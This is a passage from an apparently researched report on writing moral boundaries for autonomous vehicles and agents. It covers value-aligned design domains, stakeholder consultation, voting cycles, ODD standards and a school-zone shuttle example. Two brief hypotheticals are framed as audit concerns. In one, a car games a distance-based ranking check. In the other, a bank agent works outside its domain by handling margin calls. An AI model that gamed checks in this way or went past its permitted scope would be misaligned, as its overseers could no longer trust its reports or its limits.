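The search is exhaustive only within the model. It would find a conflict between a rule against stopping on the motorway and a duty to help at a crash only if somebody had put both into the model. The paper presents a vision, and the analysis had not yet been carried out. It also predicts that many conflicts will end in a moral gray area where the car cannot decide. The proposal is therefore more useful to a design team for discovering what a boundary must cover than as a format for the boundary.

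### Ranking the goals a car may give up

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) defines a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) for handling value conflicts, situations in which every available option compromises some relevant value. Most of these conflicts are mundane. For example, a truck driver may slow down to let another truck finish overtaking, although no rule requires it and doing so slightly delays the delivery.

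A VODD has two parts, a scope and a domain. The scope ranks goals by relative importance, and the car may sacrifice them on its own authority in line with that ranking. The ranking may be partial, and goals on the same level count as incomparable. The domain sets entry conditions for starting, invariant conditions that must hold throughout, and exit conditions for leaving. Each condition has a required level of confidence, and exit conditions also name the authority that takes over, such as a driver or a remote operator.

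In the paper's example, a car on a motorway may trade off three goals: lower emissions, a shorter journey and smooth traffic flow. The three are incomparable. The domain looks like this:

| Type | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The car does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. | It may start making these trade-offs. |
| Invariant | The car is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to exit within 30 seconds, and is still heading for location Z. | All of this must stay true. |
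| Exit | The car predicts with 85% confidence that the journey time will increase by more than the driver's tolerance of 20%. | It asks the driver for input. |
| Exit | The car predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds. | It transfers control. |

The gap between 60 and 30 seconds probably keeps the car from switching in and out of the VODD. A car that plans to exit in 45 seconds may stay in the VODD but could not have entered it. With the 20% tolerance, a one-hour journey may take up to 72 minutes before the driver has a say.

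The confidence levels also contain value judgments. Suppose that an unnecessary interruption does harm *u* and a missed one does harm *m*. If the car's confidence that an interruption is needed is *p*, interrupting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*u* and carrying on has an expected harm of *pm*. Interrupting is better when *p* is above *u*/(*u* + *m*). A threshold of 85% makes sense if an unnecessary interruption is about 5.7 times as bad as a missed one, and a threshold of 70% if it is about 2.3 times as bad. Treating the unnecessary interruption as worse seems reasonable for a late arrival but stranger for a forced exit, because a car that was 65% sure it had to leave the motorway within 30 seconds would keep control. The calculation assumes that the confidence figures are accurate probabilities and that the car decides only once, whereas a real car would keep updating its prediction.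 The paper gives no reasons for its figures, which are best read as illustrations.

The example also has a gap, because neither exit condition covers a fresh crash, which would end normal traffic and so break an invariant. The car would detect that it had left its domain but have no named authority to turn to. An engineer could find such gaps by checking that every way of breaking an invariant leads to an exit condition.

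Checking the ranking is harder. All three goals in the example are on the same level, so the car settles each trade-off by what the paper calls "situational judgement" and has no order to violate. Rakow and colleagues say that even with a strict order, it remains open what following a ranking means in general. A car that put emissions first at every moment might never reach its destination. They suggest checking patterns over time, such as whether the car puts the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance it travels. An auditor could verify this from a log, but a car could satisfy it on a 300 km trip by favoring the environment for 160 km of easy driving and ignoring it on the stretches where it mattered.

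Rankings can differ between trips. *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (AIhub, 2025), a plain-language account by the same group, gives the example of a passenger who may put punctuality before saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but might reverse the order on a leisure trip. An exit condition can also lead to another VODD, so a finished design would be a network of them. How to develop and maintain such a network is an open problem. *On the Vision of Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents Through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2026), the refereed short version, still presents the approach as a vision.

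### A certified set of world states

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, return to bounding situations, this time for agents that use a language model to plan. They define an ODD as a certified subset of all the world states that the agent could reach. Each state has five dimensions:

- physical, such as the layout of a building and its obstacles
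- perceptual, such as visibility and which sensors are working
- contextual, such as the time of day and who is present
- governance, such as who has authorized what, and where
- social or normative, such as privacy and restricted roles

The first three follow existing ODD standards. Bensalem and colleagues add the other two because a hospital may forbid a robot from crossing a crowded corridor at certain hours, even if the robot is able to.

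Inside this domain, an "autonomy envelope" sets how much freedom the agent has. It consists of an autonomy level, a set of permitted actions and tools, and the longest time the agent may run before a checkpoint. The system can therefore restrict a task without canceling it. In the paper's running example, a caregiver asks a robot in a care home to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00 and check whether the residents need water. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the system blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but still within the domain, as long as the robot stays below a speed limit.

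Some ethical rules are not in this domain at all. A separate layer checks the robot's plan against them before the robot observes anything, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The division is practical, because engineers can test such a rule on written plans, whereas only current information can reveal that a procedure has started in Room 15. But anyone reviewing the robot's moral limits has to read both layers. (The paper also derives probability bounds for the layers together, which concern enforcement more than the form of the boundary.)

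The five dimensions may interact, but the paper treats each as independently certifiable. This makes auditing easier, but in moral questions one feature often changes the significance of another. Suppose a robot may enter a bedroom by day, but at night only if the resident has called. Three of the four combinations of time and call are acceptable. If the system has to approve the time and the call separately, it cannot allow exactly those three. It has to refuse every night visit, refuse every daytime visit without a call, or allow night visits without a call. A domain defined over combinations, like that of Kang and colleagues, can express the rule exactly, though the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added.

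Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, make a similar description testable. Under their working draft, a bank would state an agent's autonomy tier, its ODD, its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. The claim about the domain is false if the agent keeps working outside it, for example if a market-research agent agrees to handle margin calls. The claim about actions is false if the agent's access rights allow more than the permitted list. If staff are supposed to approve every important action but the logs show them clicking through without thinking, the agent moves to a higher autonomy tier. The profile excludes fairness, however, so a lending agent could pass every test and still treat applicants unfairly.

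### A verdict or a deliberation

Bensalem and colleagues want a yes-or-no verdict on whether the current state is in the domain, and the same estimate of the world must always produce the same verdict. They concede that their theory does not require this consistency, but they chose it because verdicts that vary at random make audits harder. Uncertainty affects the safety margins before the verdict, through an estimate of the risk that the world is outside the domain.

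This still leaves room for most of the deliberate analysis that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for. The robot gets its answer at every door, and people can deliberate about whether the domain is right and whether the robot's conduct over a month stayed within the domain as they intended it. Recorded verdicts would help them do this, as long as they remember that consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If the robot's sensors mistake an occupied room for an empty one, it will reach the same wrong verdict every time.

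Disagreement remains over exceptions. The Delft group wants people to be able to decide that a system should depart from its boundary. In the care home, a caregiver can override the rule against entering during rest hours, but only because someone provided for that override in advance. A team that adopts yes-or-no verdicts should therefore decide early who may overrule them.

### Whether the machine settles any conflict itself

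A boundary around situations defines where a system may operate, while a ranking of values might guide what it does there. When a dog runs in front of a car on a dry motorway, the car is still inside its ODD, but the ODD doesn't specify what the car should do next. AIhub discusses a car on a suburban road that can swerve toward an oncoming car, hit the roadside barrier or injure a dog. It treats the first two options as risking only material damage, which is doubtful if there are people in either car. Applying a ranking depends on the car's forecast of what each option would sacrifice, so a car with excellent priorities can still choose badly if the forecast is wrong.

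People also disagree about whether a machine should make such choices. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, and hold that machines make no moral decisions under meaningful human control. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that people made beforehand. For example, a commander might decide before a mission that a drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone would then comply. Rakow and Schwammberger, by contrast, regard trading fuel against travel time as a moral decision and are willing to let a car make it.

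The gap between these positions depends on how complete the ranking is. If people have ranked every goal for every foreseeable situation, the car does little more than carry out their decision, but it does decide when they leave the goals incomparable, as in the motorway example. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum between carrying out a moral decision and making one, and say that placing a system on it takes expert judgment. A team uneasy about delegating moral choices can therefore still use a VODD if it ranks more of the goals or adds exit conditions that send the unranked conflicts to a person.

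| Form | What engineers can check | What they cannot check from it | Who settles a value conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region of permitted conditions | Whether each logged state or action was on the list | Whether the list is complete, or which permitted option is best | People, when they write the list |
| Moral decisions derived from rule conflicts | Whether rules in a formal model can conflict | Conflicts over values that nobody modeled | The car if it is confident enough, otherwise a person |
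| VODD | Entry, invariant and exit conditions, and patterns over a trip | Whether a single trade-off respected the ranking | The car within its scope, and a named authority outside it |
| Certified world states with an autonomy envelope | Each verdict, and the limits on actions and running time | Whether the estimate of the world was right | Mostly people, through rules and overrides |

### Matching the form to the use

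A plain region suits systems that could do grave harm and that work in places where a few observable conditions exclude most of the moral trouble. Goalkeeper is one case, and a shuttle on a closed campus could be another. The main advantage of a plain region is that outsiders can read the list of conditions and object to it. A plain region suits a city taxi less well, because the list would either be very long or exclude much of the city.

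The VODD is better for frequent, minor trade-offs where every option is tolerable and people's preferences differ, such as how a delivery fleet balances punctuality against fuel use. It is a poor choice when one of the goals is protecting someone's life, because its scope consists of things the car may sacrifice. Rakow and colleagues present the VODD as a complement to the ordinary ODD. A carmaker could use a region to decide where the car drives and a VODD to decide how it drives there.

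Care homes, hospitals and offices already have rules about who may enter a room, see a record or approve a payment. The form with governance and social dimensions fits these places because a team can copy much of the boundary from existing policies. The autonomy envelope is also useful for a language-model agent, whose tools may matter more than its surroundings. A team that does not yet know where its moral problems lie could look for conflicts among its rules and goals before choosing a form.

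Hiring software fits all of these forms badly. Each of its decisions can look acceptable even when thousands of them together discriminate, as with the coffee machine that never served old women. A check on the current state will not detect this. The VODD's patterns over time come closest to fitting because they apply to a whole record of behavior, and a hiring team would need to add such conditions to whichever form it chose.

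## Finding out whose values the boundary should express

Every form of boundary has entries that somebody must fill in, such as the hours when a robot may enter a bedroom or the goals that a car may sacrifice. A design team can fill them in from its own sense of what is reasonable, but then the boundary expresses only the team's values. The tracking condition refers to the reasons of everyone with a moral stake in what the system does, so the team has to ask other people. Existing studies cover parts of this work, and together they suggest a procedure:

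1. List the people the system affects, including those who never chose to use it.
2. Collect their reasons as well as their preferences.
3. Separate the reasons that set a limit from those that people would trade off.
4. Settle the conflicts that remain.
5. Record who decided each one, and why.

### Listing the people affected

Suppose a company wants to send driverless taxis down a narrow residential street. Its passengers have accepted its terms and can use another service if they dislike this one. The cyclists the taxis overtake and the residents whose front doors the cameras record never agreed to any terms, and they can opt out only by avoiding the street. The company will hear from unhappy customers anyway, so it should put more effort into finding the bystanders.

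Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, link reasons for a car's behavior to a useful starting list of groups: lawmakers, designers, occupants, road users in general, vulnerable road users, the local community and the general public. A team would still have to look for people who can be overlooked within these broad groups, such as ambulance crews stuck behind a stopped taxi, or would-be passengers whom the service refuses. Somebody also has to speak for small children and animals, because they cannot be interviewed.

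### Asking experts for reasons

Suryana and colleagues at Delft wanted to find out which human reasons an automated car should track in everyday driving. They interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, based in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel. They first asked open-ended questions about what a car should consider when it plans a maneuver.

The researchers separated the behavior an expert recommended, such as slowing down near pedestrians, from the reason for it, such as protecting people who are easily hurt. They sorted the reasons into thirteen categories. Ten are safety, traffic law, efficiency, comfort, fairness, the environment, local customs, public acceptance, communication with other road users, and whether the car's driving looks courteous and legitimate. The other three are constant monitoring of the road, the driver's alertness,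 and the handover of control. Five of the categories came from one expert each, so the list is better evidence of which reasons can matter than of how many people share them.

The experts then watched a video of a car behind a cyclist traveling at half the car's speed. The passenger had an important meeting. A double yellow line prohibited overtaking, and no safe passing zone was in sight, but the opposite lane was empty. Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Others expected the passenger to take control and overtake.

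Some experts also volunteered what the car *should* do, and most of them favored crossing the line. They argued that a car close behind can make a cyclist uncomfortable, and that holding up traffic can also create risks. Only one expert, a specialist in the legal side of automated driving, explicitly said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Both sides cited safety, so agreeing that safety matters most did not settle the case.

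Suryana and colleagues drew three principles from the interviews:

- Safety always comes first.
- If strict compliance with the law would get in the way of values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, the car should do what is practical, provided that safety is fully maintained.
- Obeying the law is the default, but a car may depart from it within careful constraints when a rule contradicts a more important value.

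The first principle seems to be a limit, but it cannot require the car to always minimize risk because, as one of the experts pointed out, a car allowed no risk might not move at all. A team would have to turn the principle into an acceptable level of risk, perhaps a minimum passing distance and a minimum stretch of clear road, though the interviews do not include figures for these. The team could then trade punctuality against comfort within those limits.

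The video questions also asked for predictions. An expert may predict that a car will stay in its lane because engineers programmed it to, but that prediction is about how current cars behave and is a weak guide to what people want from them.

The bigger omission is non-experts. The researchers found participants through their own professional networks and referrals, and they interviewed nobody specifically as a cyclist, resident or passenger. A later part of the questionnaire asked the experts to imagine being the cyclist and score how well the car considered their wish to feel safe. The researchers left those answers for future work, and they would be a poor substitute for asking cyclists. The study also covers only maneuvers, not whether the car should be on that road at all. In *Ethical and legal challenges of automated driving*, Diaz-Piedra, Liedo and colleagues (2023) consulted more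 widely, using workshops, interviews and focus groups to study how experts and stakeholders prioritize values.

### Turning answers into weights

Another Dutch group wants to turn people's values into a formula. Gros and three colleagues proposed an "ethical goal function" for cars in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024). In its simplest form, the function is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢuᵢ*(*Aᵢ*(*x*))

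Here *x* is a possible state of the world, and each *Aᵢ* is a moral attribute of that state, such as physical harm. The function *uᵢ* measures how good or bad a given amount of the attribute is, and *wᵢ* is the attribute's weight. Society is supposed to supply the attributes and weights, and the car then picks the action with the highest total.

In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) looked for the attributes by adapting a list from medical ethics and asking 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on a university campus, to assess it. Participants read about traffic situations, half of them life-threatening and half ordinary, and rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. They also explained their ratings and could suggest missing attributes.

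| Attribute | Average when life is at risk | Average in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Victim's responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| "Fair innings" (having had the chance of a full life) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
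| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants' suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. The large change in the score for damage to the car suggests that a boundary may need different priorities in emergencies than in ordinary driving.

The explanations are as useful as the scores, because a team that knows only what people prefer cannot tell which rule to write. Earlier experiments found that people want cars to spare children, but often could not show why. The same protection should cover wheelchair users if the reason is that children cannot get out of the way, but not if the reason is that children have had less of their lives.

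Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, then estimated weights. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, mostly students, and excluded two after attention checks. In each of 24 dilemmas, participants chose one of two actions by the car, or neither. The options varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, fair innings, legality and environmental harm. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to find the weights that best reproduced the choices. In this kind of model, if one action scores one point higher than the other, about 73% of the people who choose between them should prefer it.

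The resulting function has two stages. If only one action involves serious injury or death, the car takes the other, whatever else is at stake. If both actions fall in the same harm group, the car compares their weighted scores. A team could copy this combination of a limit and trade-offs, but the evidence for the limit is thin. No dilemma in the main experiment offered a choice between severe and mild harm, so the researchers based the limit on a pilot study.

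The model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, against 50% for guessing. Agreement between participants was weak, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weights are an average over people who often disagreed, most of whom were young and at one university. Participants also tended to call fair innings ethically problematic, yet it influenced their choices. A car that used these weights would distinguish between victims by age, which Germany's ethics commission prohibits.

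Even the way researchers present a dilemma can change the answers. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed simple drawings to 103 people and 3D animations of the same situations to 101 others. In ordinary driving, the average relevance rating for damage to the car was 3.81 with drawings and 3.11 with animations. The cause is uncertain because the two groups took part about a year apart and the formats differed in color and detail as well as movement. But a company could influence the result of a consultation by choosing the pictures, so a team should record which format it used.

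### Judging the driver as well as the driving

*Morality on the road* (2025) tests the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, in which people judge driving by the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver obeys the rules, and the outcome. The researchers analyzed answers from 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and reaches a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor crash. This gives eight versions, and each participant rated the moral acceptability of one of them from 1 to 10.

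All three components affected the ratings. The parent's character explained about 15% of the variation, the choice at the light 12%, and the outcome 4%. These figures are for the school story alone, because the model explained almost none of the variation for a second story, in which a man drives a cat to the vet. The participants' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference. If that holds more generally, a team could consult people about ordinary traffic without first settling philosophers' disagreements.

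The components also interacted. Stopping at the light raised the average rating by 3.2 points for the caring parent but only 1.8 points for the abusive one. A plain weighted sum cannot reproduce this, because it would add the same amount in both cases. It is also unclear how the result applies to a car, which has no character, though the purpose of the trip might be the closest equivalent. The participants judged human drivers after learning how the trip ended, whereas people who write a boundary have to judge risks in advance.

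### When majorities form a cycle

Suppose the taxi company avoids all these problems and gets honest, consistent rankings from everyone affected. It may still have no answer. On the narrow street, it must decide what comes first when passenger speed, bystander privacy and space for cyclists conflict. Three groups of equal size rank them as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
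| Commuters | Speed | Privacy | Space |
| Residents | Privacy | Space | Speed |
| Cyclists | Space | Speed | Privacy |

Commuters and cyclists prefer speed to privacy, so speed beats privacy by two groups to one. Privacy beats space by the same margin, because commuters and residents prefer it. But space beats speed, because residents and cyclists prefer it. Whatever the company puts first, two thirds of the people would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century.

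Scoring does not resolve the cycle. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, all three values get the same total. A statistical model like the one Gros and colleagues fitted would give the three values equal weight and predict an even split on every pair, although each pair actually splits two to one. The cycle would therefore not appear in the results.

The company could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining value. Whichever value is left out of the first vote then wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between speed and privacy, space wins in the end. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result.

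Real preferences often contain no cycle, and a team can check for one by counting the votes on each pair of options. But a clear majority may not settle the boundary either. If commuters made up 60% of the people consulted, speed would win every vote, and the cyclists could still reasonably complain about taxis passing too close.

### Ways to settle the conflict

One solution is a floor of rights that no majority can lower. The company might promise to give every cyclist 1.5 meters of space and to keep no footage that identifies a resident. People could still disagree in a cycle about anything above the floor, such as whether cyclists should get 2 meters, but the losers would lose much less. A floor suits the reasons that set limits, though someone has to justify where it is. It can also be impossible to meet. If a street is too narrow for a taxi to leave 1.5 meters when passing, the taxi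 has to wait behind the cyclist or stay off the street.

Excluding the street from the domain protects cyclists and residents but disadvantages passengers. It works best when there is another route nearby. If the company excludes every contested street, however, it in effect ranks speed last everywhere, and some residents who need a taxi at their door will not get one.

A public body could decide instead. Gros and colleagues let the legislator decide which attributes count, and in their method a public authority would normally also appoint the people who represent society in the ratings. A city council can't find a majority preference if none exists, and its own votes could also form a cycle. But it has the authority to choose, and voters can hold it to account, which is one reason to seek public approval of a domain.

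The rules could also vary by region. If most people in one town are cyclists, their ranking wins every vote there and no voting cycle arises, but a group that is a minority everywhere could lose in every town. Variation makes sense for customs such as who yields at a crossing, which differ between the Netherlands and the United States according to one expert in the Delft interviews. Another expert warned against copying unsafe local habits, such as ignoring the rules at roundabouts.

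A combination is probably best for the narrow street. The floor should apply everywhere, and taxis should stay out of places where they cannot meet it. The council can settle the rest and allow for local customs.

### Signs that the process has failed

A number that nobody outside the company helped to choose is a warning sign. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a system that makes a car replan when its path may no longer fit a stakeholder's reasons. Replanning starts when a numerical value crosses a threshold, and the paper leaves basing these thresholds on data from people to future work. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but in a commercial taxi such thresholds would express the vendor's values while being presented as the stakeholders'.

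Late consultation is harder to spot, because the company will still have surveys and meeting minutes to show. Designers can start from their own assumptions. Rakow and colleagues start from deliberately cautious ones and correct them with stakeholders' feedback, but this works only while engineers can still change the design. A reviewer can check whether the consultation took place before the company fixed its hardware and routes, and ask which conditions changed because of it. If the taxi already has cameras that cannot work without recording faces, it is probably too late to ask residents about privacy.

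A good record makes both failures easier to detect. For the passing distance, it might show that cyclists asked for 2 meters, the company wanted 1, and the council chose 1.5. It should also include the date, the council's reasons and the objections the council overruled, so that people who disagree know whom to ask for a change.

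## Writing moral conditions into a domain taxonomy

When a council decides that taxis must leave cyclists 1.5 meters of space, someone has to write that figure into a document that engineers, testers and software all use. Carmakers already have such documents for rain and road types. A team can add many of its moral conditions to them, but it must first define each one in terms of something the vehicle or its operator can observe.

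### How engineers write a physical domain

The ISO standard *Road Vehicles*, numbered 34503 and dating from 2023, provides a taxonomy, a hierarchy of attributes for describing the conditions in which an automated vehicle drives. It has three main branches:

- Scenery includes zones, lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges belong here too, although parts of them change.
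- Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connection.
- Dynamic elements are the other people and vehicles on or beside the road, and the automated vehicle itself.

Each branch divides further. Weather, for example, contains air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall. An engineer works at the level of detail the project needs and includes a value, excludes it, or includes it only under a condition. The boundaries have to be objective so that different readers interpret them the same way.

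Like manufacturers, a city council can use this hierarchy. Under the standard, it can write its own ODD definition when it buys an automated transport service, and developers should compare their ODD with stakeholders' requirements before deployment. A council could therefore give a manufacturer its moral conditions in the same format as its requirements for hills and junctions. The standard already contains some of the vocabulary for these conditions. It defines vulnerable road users as people without protection, including pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders and people with disabilities, but someone still has to decide how the vehicle should treat them.

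Simulators and other software need a stricter format. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, proposes a language for ODDs in its *OpenODD* concept. Machines should be able to read and search it, companies should be able to exchange and extend it, and every attribute should be measurable. A tester could then automatically check whether a recorded drive stayed inside the domain, or list the scenarios that entered or left the domain between two versions. Comparing versions would be especially useful for moral conditions because it would reveal that somebody had relaxed a limit. ASAM also wants people who do not specialize in computer languages to be able to read the result, and for a moral boundary those people should include the residents of the street.

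### A specification as a set of statements

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a mathematical account of what such a document does. Each attribute *Aᵢ* has a set of possible values *Dᵢ*. The operational domain is then

*OD* = *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *Dₙ*

which is the set of all combinations of values. A statement compares one attribute with one value, and a specification joins statements using "and" and "not". The ODD is the subset of *OD* for which the specification is true.

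Shakeri's example is a system for motorways, without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h:

(road type = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

If there are three road types, there are six combinations of road type and pedestrian presence, and the specification permits one of them. The vehicle is inside its ODD whenever all three statements are true. Even this short translation changes the meaning slightly, because "up to 60" includes exactly 60 km/h and the formula excludes it. The difference is negligible at that speed, but translating a moral condition can lose more of its meaning.

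Leaving out a statement can matter more than wording it badly. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that doesn't mention an attribute allows all of that attribute's values. If an engineer deletes the statement about pedestrians, the system may drive on motorways whether or not people are walking there, and two of the six combinations are now acceptable. The assumption is reasonable for smoke if the vehicle's sensors work in smoke, but for a moral attribute it means that an oversight permits something nobody decided to allow.

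A restrictive default, which excludes whatever the specification does not mention, is safer than a permissive one. But neither default helps when an attribute is missing from the taxonomy. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to a given list, meaning that every attribute on that list has a yes-or-no boundary. If children are not on the list, the specification can pass a completeness check without mentioning them.

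Shakeri also objects to the common phrase "ODD taxonomy", because the taxonomy describes the operational domain and each manufacturer selects from it. Several manufacturers could therefore share one description of a street where children walk, but each would make its own commitment about how to drive there.

### Adding people and the vehicle

Many moral conditions concern what happens inside the vehicle, such as whether a passenger is ill. The three branches of the ISO hierarchy mostly describe conditions outside it, although an annex discusses internal ones. China's national standard GB/T 45312-2025, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), uses a wider concept, the operational design condition, which consists of the ODD plus the state of the driver, passengers and vehicle.

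OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source project that transcribed the standard, counts 144 elements in seven categories. Five describe the surroundings, one the people on board, and one the vehicle. The wider concept has also spread beyond China. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Test Protocol for Intelligent Driving* (2026), from Southeast Asia's car safety rating program, defines it in nearly the same way.

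A manufacturer chooses the elements it needs from the Chinese standard and declares each one "allowed" or "not allowed". For some elements, such as lane width, it gives a range. The system must recognize an element whether or not it is allowed. If the element is allowed, the system must keep driving. If not, it must either refuse to start or respond in a reasonable way as it leaves its domain. The manufacturer may add its own elements if they fit the hierarchy and do not conflict with the existing ones. The standard already includes school campuses as an example of a special area.

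Moral elements could therefore be added to the list, but the standard also requires that the system can identify every element continuously. That excludes "child in distress" unless something on board can recognize distress throughout the trip. If nothing can, the team has to address the moral reason another way, such as by changing the timetable or giving a duty to a remote operator.

GB/T standards are recommendations. A separate mandatory standard for the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

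### How definitions have gone wrong

Physical ODDs had problems before anyone tried to add moral conditions to them. For *Setting AI in context* (2022), Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues interviewed 13 people about how they defined the domains of automated driving systems. Seven worked for two large suppliers, four for carmakers, and the other two for a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

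Some of their complaints were about vague wording, such as specifications that called for "good weather conditions" when nobody could say exactly what that meant. Others were about missing information. Engineers had to make assumptions about the surroundings but did not record them as such, so colleagues later could not tell them from facts. The people who programmed a function often had no part in defining where it would work, and sometimes had no direct contact with whoever had written the requirements. There was also no accepted way to show that an ODD was complete.

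The interviewees did not agree on where to begin. One described starting with the intended use and exploring the conditions in which it would occur, and another described starting with a provisional ODD and adjusting it and the uses "back and forth" until they matched. When teams were unsure of the real conditions, they tended to define the ODD too narrowly and expand it in small steps.

This study was small, centered on one supplier, and predates the ISO standard. All the interviewees complained that there was no common format, which the standard has since partly fixed. Most also wanted ODDs to cover the vehicle's internal state and the driver's behavior, as the Chinese standard now does. But even with a common format, teams can still leave assumptions unrecorded and programmers out of meetings. These failures would probably be worse for moral conditions. An engineer who finds an unexplained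 rain limit can at least test the car in the rain, but an unexplained rule about children gives no clue to what it was meant to protect.

### From a reason to an entry

Suppose a town runs a small Level 4 shuttle between its railway station and its hospital. It has no driver, but passengers can talk to a remote operator. The route passes the front gate of a primary school, where some children walk to class alone. The council wants the shuttle to take special care around them, and the team can turn this wish into an entry in five steps:

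1. **Name the reason.** A young child may step into the road without warning and may not get out of the way in time.
2. **Choose an observable sign.** A camera cannot see that a child is unaccompanied, but software can estimate heights and distances. The team might look for a person under 1.4 meters tall, within 2 meters of the lane, with no taller person within 1 meter.
3. **Set the values and the limit.** The attribute has two values, present and absent. When such a child is present, the shuttle may drive at no more than 10 km/h.
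4. **State the exception.** The limit does not apply where a fence separates the sidewalk from the road. The exception also needs an observable sign, in this case a fence on the shuttle's map. An exception for "where it is clearly safe" would bring back the judgment that the entry was supposed to replace.
5. **Name the owner.** The council's road safety officer answers for the entry and can change it.

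The rule can then take a form that a computer can check:

NOT (unaccompanied child near the lane AND no fence AND speed above 10 km/h)

Shakeri leaves conditional statements for future work, but "not" and "and" are enough to express this one. Without the condition, declaring unaccompanied children "not allowed" would put the shuttle outside its domain every morning, while declaring them "allowed" would leave nothing in the entry to make it slow down. The ISO format has conditional entries, and the Chinese standard lets a manufacturer record associations between elements, which could link the presence of unaccompanied children to the shuttle's speed.

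The rule also needs a time allowance. If a child comes out from behind a parked van while the shuttle is doing 25 km/h, the shuttle immediately breaks the rule, whatever it does next. Braking at a comfortable 2 meters per second squared, the shuttle takes 2.1 seconds to slow to 10 km/h, so an allowance of 3 seconds would leave about 0.9 seconds to detect the child. (If the child is about to step out, the shuttle should brake much harder, but that is part of driving competently anywhere.) Shakeri's simple statements cannot express such an interval.

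### When the sign misses the reason

Many eleven-year-olds are taller than 1.4 meters, so the rule would miss some of the school's oldest pupils. It would also apply to short adults who can look after themselves. And if a taller person within 1 meter is a stranger waiting to cross, the shuttle would treat a child who is alone as accompanied.

Any height limit will misclassify some people, so the team should compare the harm from each kind of mistake. Slowing down for a short adult delays the passengers by a few seconds. Failing to slow down for a child could do far more harm. This is a reason to raise the limit to 1.5 meters and accept more unnecessary slowing. The team could go further and have the shuttle slow down during school hours for anyone standing alone near the lane, regardless of height.

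The reason also covers many people who use wheelchairs, because they may be unable to get out of the way quickly. The sign covers them only because a seated person is usually less than 1.5 meters tall. If an engineer later replaced the height estimate with software that judges age from faces, the new sign would be better at finding children but would no longer cover adults in wheelchairs. The engineer might notice this if the reason were written beside the sign.

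Using a sign can also lead to discrimination, even when the rule doesn't mention disability or income. A team might choose slurred speech as a sign that a passenger is ill, since it can be a symptom of a stroke. But some people with cerebral palsy always speak that way, and an operator would question them on every trip. Or the company might try to protect passengers from assault by using recorded crime as its sign of a dangerous stop. The shuttle could then avoid the poorest part of town and fail to serve the people there who most need a ride to the hospital.

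A reviewer can look for such problems by listing the people who show the sign even though the reason does not apply to them, and those who do not show it even though the reason does apply. If either list is mostly one social group, the team should look for another sign. The reviewer will need help from people in the affected groups, since a team that has never met someone with cerebral palsy is unlikely to think of the problem with speech.

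### The shuttle's full entry

The entry for the school stretch needs five attributes. All the values are illustrative, and a real town would have to settle its own.

| Attribute | Reason | Observable sign | Values and limit | Exception | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccompanied child near the lane | A child may step out without warning and fail to get clear in time | Person under 1.5 m tall within 2 m of the lane, with no taller person within 1 m | Present or absent. If present, at most 10 km/h, reached within 3 seconds | A fence on the map separates the sidewalk from the lane | Council's road safety officer |
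| School hours | Children arrive and leave in crowds | Clock and school calendar | 07:45–08:45 and 14:45–15:45 on school days. The lower speed limit then applies | The school changes the times for a particular day | Head teacher |
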